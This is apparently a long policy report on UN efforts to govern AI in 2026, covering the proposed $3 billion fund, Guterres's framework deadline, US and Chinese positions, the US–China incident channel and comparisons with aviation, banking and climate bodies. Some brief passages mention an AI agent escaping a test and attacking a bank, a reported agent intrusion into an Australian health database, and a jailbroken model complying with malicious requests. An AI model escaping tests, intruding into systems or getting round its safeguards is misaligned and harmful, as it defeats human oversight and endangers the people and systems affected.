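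Three billion dollars is a lot for the UN to raise, but the five big American technology companies would spend that much in about a day and a half at the rate the World Bank projected for 2026. The sum is also only a twentieth of the target for the Africa AI Fund that governments endorsed in Kigali.

If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about $22 million. An advanced AI chip costs roughly $35,000, so that would buy around 600 chips and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or engineers. By comparison, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. The fund would therefore probably do more good by paying for regional computing centres and shared testing teams than by giving every country a little.

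Testing in local languages looks like a particularly good use of the money. The Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building the day before the Bridgetown summit, and allAfrica reports that it described the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find where they are unsafe. A team of linguists, nurses and programmers can do this without owning a large data centre, and companies could use the results to improve their models.

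Governments, companies and foundations could all contribute. Companies have a commercial reason to help, since a trained user in Dhaka may become a customer. They might prefer to give free use of their computers and models, which costs them less than giving cash but would make the recipients more dependent on them. The United States has cut its funding for the UN, so a large American government contribution looks unlikely.

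Voluntary pledges are also easy to break. The United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014, as much as Guterres wanted for the whole AI fund, and had paid $2 billion of it by 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the rest and a newer pledge.

In late November 2026, nine months after Guterres named the figure, UN News still described the AI fund as a proposal. It mentioned no pledges to the fund in its coverage of the summit.

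### What did the November call add?

Guterres's main addition on 23 November was a proposed one-year deadline for developing the framework, which he urged countries to back with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

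He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. In aviation, a near miss is when two planes almost collide, and pilots report these so others can avoid the same mistake. The AI equivalent might be an agent that tries to break out of a test and fails. Such reports would be especially useful to countries with few experts, which could learn about a danger before it harmed anyone there. But companies would be tempted not to report near misses, because they are embarrassing and outsiders may never hear of them otherwise.

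To show why the UN should lead, the Secretary-General said 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be true as stated, since every UN member could already take part in the Assembly's resolutions on AI. He probably meant something closer to the 2024 count of 118 excluded countries.

A year is very little time, since states needed eleven months just to agree on how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work. The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a text, so states would first have to decide who should write the framework.

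Guterres had set an ambitious deadline before. In September 2025 he wanted states to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiations.

Countries could probably meet the new deadline with a short, voluntary text, because they could borrow from existing standards and the work of national AI safety institutes. Independent oversight would be much harder to agree on. Most governments might accept a committee that read companies' reports, but the United States, which rejected global governance of AI in September, would almost certainly refuse to accept inspectors with access to unreleased models.

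### What depends on his successor?

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, 38 days after he set the deadline. By late September, the Security Council had held three straw polls on eight candidates to succeed him without a clear favourite, ABC News reported. Any permanent member can veto a candidate, so the United States or China could block someone who seemed likely to campaign for international control of AI.

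The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue should continue whoever succeeds Guterres, because a General Assembly resolution established them. The framework and the fund are less secure. They were still proposals when Guterres spoke in Bridgetown, and a successor with other priorities could stop pursuing them.

Kofi Annan showed how much a committed Secretary-General can do. In April 2001 he called for a large global fund to fight AIDS and other diseases, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria was operating by January 2002. Annan then had almost five more years in office to press governments for money. Guterres named his $3 billion target ten months before the end of his term.

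His successor will also influence the UN's scientific advice on AI by recommending the Panel's next members when the current terms end in early 2029.

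## How did the United States and China respond?

The United States rejected global rules for AI. China wanted the UN to lead in making them, which was much closer to what developing countries had asked for. But neither government publicly offered other countries any power over how its own companies build AI, and the two made their own arrangement for handling AI incidents before the general debate ended.

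### What Trump and Kratsios said

In late September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (Manila Times, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). On 19 November he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

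Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave the Security Council a more careful version on 23 September. He did not object to countries talking about AI, but warned that their dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He added that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His tone had softened a little since then, but the policy seems the same.

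Gold calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting American AI to speed up without government ground rules. That is mostly fair, though Javier Milei of Argentina would have agreed with Trump, and Nigeria's vice-president shared some of his impatience with fear of AI.

### The American case at its strongest

The first American argument is about growth. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Like Milei's case against regulating in advance, this argument should appeal especially to poor countries, because they have the most to lose if rules delay useful tools.

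The second is about who should decide. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, summed up his 2025 speech as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. American voters can remove a president over a failed AI policy but have no such power over a UN committee. Most members of the General Assembly also have no frontier AI companies, so they could vote for strict rules and bear little of the immediate burden.

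The Trump administration also distrusts international organisations themselves. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many of them, including the UN, had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The concern about Chinese companies has some basis. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that they were proposing facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many African governments adopt as policy. A UN process can therefore help companies that supply an authoritarian government sell surveillance technology to police forces in other countries.

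Together, these arguments make a good case against a hastily written, detailed treaty. They are much less convincing as objections to the Global Dialogue, which cannot make rules for anyone. The argument from democracy also raises a problem for people outside the United States, who cannot vote for the American president either. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government's June order against two Anthropic models made both unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A company in Nairobi that relied on one of them had no say in the order.

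That decision also shows that the administration is willing to restrict AI when it makes the rules itself, so its objection is at least partly to other governments making them.

### The American export programme

The main American offer to other countries is to sell them AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which supports the sale of complete packages, with everything from the chips to the finished applications. Each package has to include:

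- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures to protect the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

Groups of companies put together the packages and propose them to the US Commerce Department, naming the countries or regions where they want to sell. The department chooses among the proposals after consulting other parts of the government. The chosen groups can seek federal loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risks and money for feasibility studies. They must still obey American export controls and the rules on who may use the products.

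Buying AI as a package could suit a government that has some money but few engineers. Ghana's health ministry, for example, might find it hard to buy chips from one company, a model from another and diagnostic software from a third, and then make them work together securely. A package could save it years. In February 2026 the US administration also announced a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, to help partner countries use AI.

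But most of the programme is export finance, and the loans have to be repaid. The companies also choose where to sell, and have little reason to choose a country with few paying customers and unreliable electricity. Buying every part from one group would deepen a country's dependence, and the order gives buyers no vote on American export controls or the companies' terms of use.

The order's stated aim is for other countries to adopt "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models". The administration therefore does not object to AI rules spreading around the world, provided they are American and other countries adopt them along with American AI products.

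At a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, Helberg argued for "innovation sovereignty", by which he means the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as the alternative to building everything at home. This makes economic sense, because no small country can make its own chips, models and software. But it does not address the worry behind South Africa's demand for "sovereign AI capacity", which is that a foreign government might switch the system off.

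### China's support for the UN

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 23 September that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that developing countries should have more representation and a stronger voice, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The News International reported that he also warned against "digital hegemony" by the major powers.

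He also said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services. He argued that forcing countries to pick a side would hurt small and medium-sized states most and split the world into incompatible technical standards. He was presumably complaining about American export controls and partnerships such as Pax Silica. The complaint is reasonable, since a clinic that has to replace all its software because of a dispute between two great powers gains nothing from the change.

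Fu repeated much of this on 24 November, when he told the Council that governments should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

Mia Mottley of Barbados or Judith Suminwa Tuluka of DR Congo could have endorsed most of the September statement, but it was less specific about what China would do. Fu wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with humans keeping the final decision in military uses. The Xinhua account mentions no limit on frontier models, inspections of Chinese companies or deadline. Fu also hoped for a framework with "broad consensus", which might let China block anything it disliked.

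The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which seems about right. Supporting the UN requires China to give up fairly little as long as the UN's AI bodies cannot make rules. A proposal to let foreign experts examine an unreleased Chinese model would be the real test of that support, but China has not had to vote on one.

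### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China supported the UN but was also building an AI organisation outside it. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. The Global Partnership on AI is older, but it works through the OECD and is not a separate intergovernmental organisation.

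The number of members is uncertain. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, gives 29 signatories, most of them low- or middle-income countries, but does not list them. Pakistan is one confirmed founder. Countries that signed may also have to ratify the founding agreement before they become members.

Mills says WAICO is drawing in poorer countries faster than the UN's institutions can reach them, but this is hard to accept because far more countries attended the Global Dialogue the same month. Even if all of WAICO's 29 signatories were developing countries, they would be only about a fifth of the Group of 77. However, joining an organisation is a bigger commitment than sending a delegation to Geneva for two days.

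WAICO's stated emphasis is on technology transfer and development, which Bangladesh's prime minister asked for at the UN. Its powers are much less clear. Neither Fu nor Mills describes a voting system, a budget or any authority to make binding rules, and these will decide whether members get a real say. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed, is a precedent. It opened in Beijing in 2016, and more than 100 countries have joined, including Britain and Germany. China holds slightly more than a quarter of the votes, and the biggest decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone. If WAICO had a similar rule, Pakistan could take part in decisions but could not outvote China.

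China also runs a looser group at the UN, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. China and Zambia co-hosted one of its meetings in 2025, where Fu promised to protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI on an equal footing, China Daily reported. A later event had more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to Fudan University.

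### Free models and training

China's most useful offer is probably its open-weight models, which come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many have licences that let anyone use and change them, and sell products based on them, without paying. A university in Lusaka could download one and adapt it to Bemba without applying to Beijing or buying a government package.

In 2025 the national AI programme of Singapore, a close partner of the United States, built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model. Earlier versions had used American models. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

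The models have drawbacks. Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the government's political line, and some of the models avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. A school that used one to teach history would have to watch for this. The models can also be less safe. When a US government testing centre used a common trick to get round safeguards in 2025, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre had an interest in that result and the models it tested are now old, but a bank should repeat the test before it gives any open model access to customers' accounts.

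The training offers are smaller. In September 2024 China promised to hold ten AI courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. If each trained 100 people, the total would be 1,000 for more than 130 countries. Courses like these can help a ministry where nobody understands AI, but they will not give a country a research community.

### What does each government want?

The stated goals of Trump's executive order include extending American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that the administration treats being first in technology as a matter of national security, which lets it oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. That fits what Kratsios told the Council, and a supporter of the policy might describe it similarly.

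Both countries also have commercial interests at stake. American companies are spending enormous sums on data centres and need customers to cover the cost. Chinese companies want customers who feel free to ignore American pressure, so they benefit from the "right to choose" that Fu defended, which includes the right to buy Chinese products. Companies can also profit from giving models away, because users may later pay them for cloud services or support.

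The Trump administration wants few new limits on American companies from abroad. China already regulates its AI companies quite strictly, but does not want foreigners judging how it uses AI on its own people. In November Fu opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs. A UN framework built on that principle might well not restrict censorship or surveillance, which would suit some African and Asian governments as well as China's.

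Mills argues that China sees international AI institutions as a way to promote its own model of governance. That is probably true, but the American government is doing something similar through exports. A self-interested offer can still be a good one. For example, a nurse with a working translation tool has little reason to care why someone built it.

### The deal on AI incidents

The United States and China also agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. Economic officials had discussed early warnings in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments published slightly different descriptions of the agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

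| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The different names may mean the same thing, since Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". But researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether the channel covered a blackout caused by an ordinary Chinese chatbot.

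Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The report also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

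Bessent wanted to go further than warnings, and on 11 November he said he hoped the United States and China would compare their standards for testing large models, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). His government was therefore willing to discuss with its main rival some of the subjects it did not want the UN to govern.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise would be much broader. But "involved" is a weak word that could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets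 an hour. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The new AI safety channel between the United States and China benefits other countries if it stops an accident from turning into a war, which would badly damage developing countries that trade with the two. Experts cited in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

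But neither government has promised to warn anyone else. Suppose a Chinese agent escaped from a test and attacked an American bank through computers in Kenya. Beijing might alert Washington within the hour, while Kenya's government learned about it from the news. Even Australia, a close American ally, learned only months later that the OpenAI agent had intruded into its health database, The News International reported.

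Countries have a better arrangement for nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the radiation from the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and only five months later, countries adopted a convention on early notification. A member that has an accident likely to affect other countries must tell them what happened, when and where. The United States and China both belong to the convention, so they have already accepted a duty to notify for a different technology.

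### Malaysia tries to deal with both

Most developing countries would prefer to take what is useful from both the United States and China, but Malaysia's attempt shows how hard this can be.

Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia over four years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also has large operations there. Many of the country's data centres depend on American chips. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, a deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would use Huawei chips in a national AI system, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. The system was also going to use a DeepSeek model.

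The US Commerce Department had warned six days earlier that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the day after she made them, without explanation. The trade ministry said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it. In July Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or passing on advanced American AI chips, which the United States suspected were reaching China through the region.

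The pressure on Malaysia was about chips, where the United States has most of the power because Huawei cannot supply nearly enough to replace Nvidia's. Malaysia did not have to give up Chinese investment or Chinese models. This suggests that other governments could rent American chips, run Chinese open models on them and keep their data in a form they can move to another supplier. An American export package that includes models as well as chips would make this harder.

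A poorer country without Malaysia's land and electricity would have had less bargaining power. Malaysia's government had already learned that a supplier's government can put pressure on a customer before its foreign minister asked for partnership at the General Assembly in 2026.

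## Would rules made by all countries work better than rules made by a few?

Whether rules made by all countries work better depends on what the rules are for. The United States and China could agree within days to halt a dangerous training run, whereas UN members needed eleven months to settle how a panel and an annual meeting would work. But a system for reporting AI incidents is not much use if most countries don't take part.

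Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. One argument for this is that it would be fairer. Another is that the rules would work better, which is easier to test than fairness.

### Why include everyone?

The fairness argument draws on bad experiences in other areas of international policy. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026) explains that many countries are still trying to change international tax and debt systems that others designed, and that they see the UN as a way to avoid the same trouble with AI. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he knows their reasoning well but is hardly neutral. The Stimson Center reports that Guyana and Somalia warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism" in 2025, and that Algeria warned against using Africa as a "lab rat" for new technologies.

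But fairness does not determine how much say each country should get. If every state has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu has about 140,000 times as much say as a citizen of India.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks effectiveness may be the better argument. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) writes that a regime has to be global to work, because companies can move to countries with looser rules and criminals can hide there. He was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body that counted the 118 excluded countries.

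Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem for cheap, widely available AI tools than for frontier models. A company training a frontier model cannot easily move to a country with no rules, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and probably the US government's permission to export the chips. Someone who sells voice-cloning software needs almost none of this. The gaps will matter more for frontier models as training gets cheaper.

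Harm from AI seems to be spreading. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of the rise must reflect greater attention to AI. The report, by a largely Chinese team with a Cambridge co-leader, favours a system centred on the UN. One of its reasons is that when rich states set the standards, everyone else pays more to comply.

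Local knowledge is a further reason to include more countries. The African Union's AI strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level (such as bias and misuse of data), structural (such as unemployment) and risks to African values. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, mainly sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are. The African Union's environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, according to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. A committee of officials from countries with reliable water might never have thought to list the threat to water supplies. It could ask other countries which risks they face, but it would be free to ignore their answers.

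Supporters of universal talks often add that countries are more willing to follow rules they helped write. This is plausible, but the record is mixed. Okolo and Raji note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but of the five, only Uruguay has since signed it. The United States spent years in talks on how to verify the treaty banning biological weapons, then rejected the draft in 2001. Taking part may make a government more willing to accept a text, but it does not outweigh a change of president or strong objections to the contents.

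### Why keep the group small?

Talks among all countries can be very slow. States put autonomous weapons on the agenda of a UN arms forum in 2014, and an expert group has met every year since 2017. Chesterman observes that governments more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Arguments over what counts as an autonomous weapon have slowed the talks further.

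That forum works by consensus, however, so any one member can hold it up. A vote would be quicker, but the outvoted powers might stay away, as the nuclear-armed states did from the treaty banning their weapons.

Universal agreements also tend to be weak. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, states commit to making their digital laws comply with human rights law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. He adds that a weak start is not always bad, because human rights law began with wide participation and weak obligations. But AI is moving much too fast to wait as long as human rights law did. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948, and the two main treaties based on it did not take effect until 1976.

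Countries also differ in their power to stop a dangerous project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the first members of an executive council that could later admit other states with power over AI development. A small coalition seems right for a halt to frontier training in the next year or two, because fewer parties would make the agreement more responsive. Barbados, for example, has no frontier laboratories to close, so waiting for its vote would only delay the halt.

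Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a different small group, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share chips. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) replies that a closed group would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the risks are, including in countries outside the coalition, and governments are unlikely to cooperate with a system they had no say in.

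His point about verification is good, but verification would not require all 193 UN members. To check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors would need access to the countries that make advanced chips or host large data centres. These number perhaps a few dozen, including Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies, so legitimacy is a better reason to include the rest.

Larger groups also give governments more chances to trade votes. A Pacific island state with no view on testing AI models might back another country's position in return for support on sea-level rise, and the AI rule would then reflect a bargain about something else. But small groups do this too. Washington and Beijing discussed AI at the same meetings as trade and chip controls. Such trades can also be the only way poor countries gain anything, as with the fund in the ozone treaty.

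The most troubling objection is that some governments want rules that protect their control over their own citizens. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Russia, Iran and a few others as rejecting multilateral cooperation on AI in the name of sovereignty. Others may join the talks to influence the rules. Russia proposed the UN's cybercrime convention, which lets states ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime that can carry a sentence of four years or more. In some countries, such crimes could include criticising the president.

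The same negotiations also give some reassurance. In August 2024 Iran tried to delete a clause stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of free expression and other rights. Only 23 states voted for the deletion, while 102 voted against and 26 abstained, so many developing countries must have voted to keep the protection. Leaving the rules to a small group would not solve the problem either, since any group able to control frontier AI would have to include China.

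### How do existing bodies divide power?

Aviation, banking and climate science each have an international body that combines universal and selective elements differently.

| | Civil aviation (ICAO) | Banking (Basel Committee) | Climate science (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 193 states | Central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions | 195 governments |
| Who drafts | Expert groups | Members' own specialists | Hundreds of scientists |
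| Who decides | An elected council of 36 states | The members, by consensus | All the governments, by consensus |
| Poorer countries' formal power | Half the council seats in 2025 | A few large emerging economies belong | An equal place in approving the reports |
| Legal force | States must apply the standards or report that they differ | None until a country writes them into its own law | None, because the reports are not rules |

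The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets technical standards for flying. Its founding treaty requires members to balance three groups of states when they elect its Council. ICAO (2025) lists ten states in the first group, those of "chief importance in air transport", including the United States, China and Brazil. The second group is made up of states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the third ensures that every major region has a place. Of the 36 Council members listed by Aero Latin News (2025), 18 are low- or middle-income countries, including Mali and Uganda.

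At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a commission of 19 technical experts reviews each draft standard, all member states and the industry can comment, and the Council adopts the result by a two-thirds vote. A majority of member states can still reject it afterwards. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* puts the usual time from proposal to adoption at about two years. Two years is slow for AI, but ICAO's process shows that a body with 193 members can make detailed rules without decades of talks.

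Carrying out the rules has been harder. Countries scored an average of 69 per cent on ICAO's measure of safety oversight in 2025, and keeping enough qualified technical staff was one of the main weaknesses, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Sub-Saharan Africa averaged about 60 per cent for putting the standards into practice, according to BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports*. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 12.13 a year earlier but still far above the world average of 1.32. African states have seats on the Council, but many cannot afford enough inspectors.

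The Basel Committee writes rules for banks, such as how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. South Africa is its only African member. The small group moved quickly after the 2008 financial crisis and published its main response, Basel III, in December 2010.

The Basel banking rules then spread far beyond the countries that wrote them. According to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and developing countries*, 81 jurisdictions reported steps towards adopting at least one part of Basel III. But Jones and Zeitz, in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, found that adoption outside the Basel Committee was mostly shallow and very selective. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019), in *Mind the gap*, warn that copying the standards wholesale brings poorer countries substantial costs and risks. Many regulators still adopt the standards, partly because they worry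 about their reputation with foreign investors and banks.

AI standards could easily spread in the same way. If a group of rich countries created a certificate for safe AI, a bank in Dhaka might need it to do business in London, even though Bangladesh did not help write its tests.

Basel's defenders can answer that selective adoption is sensible. *Room to manoeuvre*, from the same Oxford programme, points out that non-members are free to adapt the rules to their own banks. Membership does not guarantee compliance either. The United States helped write Basel III but missed the 2023 start date for its last part.

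Governments agree on the outline of each report by the climate panel, the IPCC, scientists write it, and governments then approve the summary line by line. Developing countries have gained many more places among the scientists. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* shows that fewer than 20 per cent of the first report's authors, in 1990, worked at institutions in the Global South. For the seventh, the IPCC appointed 664 experts, 51 per cent of them from developing countries or former communist economies in transition (IPCC 2025). The two measures differ slightly, but the increase is clearly large. Even so, Carbon Brief's *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* shows that Britain and the United States supplied 114 of the 664.

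These comparisons can't prove that one design is best, because the subjects differ so much. ICAO benefits because an airliner has to land somewhere, and the country where it lands can turn it away. An AI model can reach users over the internet without anyone's permission. A universal AI body would need another way to enforce its rules, such as an agreement among many governments to buy only certified systems.

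### Does a seat bring influence?

The best evidence comes from tax. OECD members used to set most of the rules for taxing multinational companies among themselves, but since the mid-2010s the OECD has opened the talks to non-members, in theory as equals. Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina interviewed 48 people involved in the talks and examined attendance records when the expanded group had 137 members. They found that the expansion had made little difference to how many lower-income countries attended the technical meetings where officials do most of the practical work, and that most members were fairly silent.

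Countries outside both the OECD and the G20 made up 67 per cent of the members but only 11 per cent of those who attended the technical meetings between 2015 and 2019. Regular trips to Paris were expensive, the discussions moved fast, and the OECD did not routinely translate documents in time. One official from an emerging economy described reading the papers on the plane while still running a department at home. Some governments had also joined for prestige or technical help, or under pressure from the EU, and did not intend to influence the rules.

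When negotiations overrun, countries can lose their say even if they all have an equal right to object. The March 2023 session to approve the IPCC's last synthesis report ran about two days late, and many delegates from developing countries had to leave before it ended, which left their governments with nobody in the room to raise an objection.

It also matters when countries join the talks. Good Authority describes lower-income countries repeatedly joining tax talks after powerful states had settled the main terms. At the League of Nations, the great powers made decisions in 1925 and presented them to newcomers as settled two years later. This supports the demand for a say in AI rules now, even if the first texts are weak.

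But African officials also had a success in the tax talks. In 2018 the OECD was about to approve guidance that could have strengthened a method many of them opposed, because it tends to move taxable profits to the countries where companies have their headquarters. The officials had formed a technical committee that met before the main sessions to agree on a position. They withheld their consent at the last moment and won a sentence stating that the guidance did not extend the method to countries that had not adopted it.

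It was one sentence in a technical document, but it protected those countries in later tax disputes and treaty talks. A few well-prepared people achieved more than dozens of silent members had. This is good evidence for the common African position that Research ICT Africa wants on AI, though the tactic might work less well in AI talks. The officials in Paris could block something richer countries wanted, while the United States may be happy if UN talks on AI produce nothing.

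Attendance at AI meetings is therefore a poor measure of influence. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* argues for judging the Global Dialogue by its follow-through, and suggests it needs a few priority projects with named leaders from different regions and a clear reporting cycle. Other useful measures would be how many specialists each delegation sends, how often they speak and whether any of their wording reaches the final text.

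### Small groups that draft and large groups that approve

A system that includes all countries could keep some of the speed of a small group by having a few experts write the drafts. For example, 20 experts, half of them from developing countries, could draft a standard on reporting AI incidents in a few months. Every government could then comment, and an elected council could adopt the standard unless a majority of all states rejected it. The countries with the largest AI industries could have guaranteed seats on the council, as in the International Civil Aviation Organization. Some developing countries would dislike that, but the United States and China would have little reason to join without those seats.

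A small group could also start and add members later. The Lowy Institute's *The minilateral moment is passing* warns that small groups work because they exclude others, and that they lose this advantage as they grow, as the G20 has with its sprawling agenda. The important decisions may also have been made before new members join. The founders could reduce this second problem by promising to review the rules with everyone who had joined by a certain date, though they might well regret the promise.

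Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours many small coalitions linked by the UN. The idea came from the Geneva meeting and is called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Some coalitions would pool computing power, while others would write standards for tasks such as detecting deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree on a minimum by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that can be used across borders. A start-up in San José could then prove just once that its product was safe, without paying for a new certificate in every market. Chatham House accepts that this approach could not bind the United States or China, and that badly handled coalitions might divide the rules further.

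The policy researcher Bella Wilkinson also thought that universal agreement on AI was unachievable in the current political climate but that coalitions could agree on priorities, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). This is probably the most realistic view for the next few years. A coalition that writes a good common test can offer it to everyone else, as long as outsiders can also help revise it. If they can't, developing countries could end up able to use the systems for checking AI but with no part in governing them, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns.

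Governments could also use different forums for safety and for access. The United States and China would handle emergencies involving frontier AI, and the UN would deal with training, computing power and tests in more languages. This is already happening to some extent. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance advancing at three levels in September: coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's universal processes.

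Negotiating AI safety and access to AI separately makes practical sense, since containing an escaped AI agent and funding a computing centre in Lusaka usually require different experts. But it could leave developing countries with less to bargain with. If the leading powers need their help to inspect data centres or report incidents, these countries can ask for computing power and training in return. If the safety talks happen elsewhere, the access forum may have many members but no money to distribute. A single agreement could avoid this by releasing funds as countries set up their reporting offices, even if different experts negotiated the two parts.

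## What had the demand achieved by December 2026?

Ten weeks after the general debate, developing countries had gained very little. An Assembly committee had approved a resolution on AI that repeated several of their requests, but 57 countries voted against it, and it would not be binding. France and Britain had started new efforts on AI safety, but the French one had no low- or middle-income countries among its first signatories. The clearest step towards new rules concerned weapons, which the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are not allowed to discuss.

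| Demand | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A seat | Every state could vote on the committee's resolution and can attend the next Global Dialogue, but poorer ones still lacked secure funding to take part |
| A hand in drafting | Three developing countries co-sponsored the resolution, and one signed the French-led declaration after its release |
| Access and money | The resolution supports technology transfer, but nobody had announced a pledge to the proposed $3 billion fund |
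| A binding agreement | No talks on civilian AI, and two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons that may not be binding |

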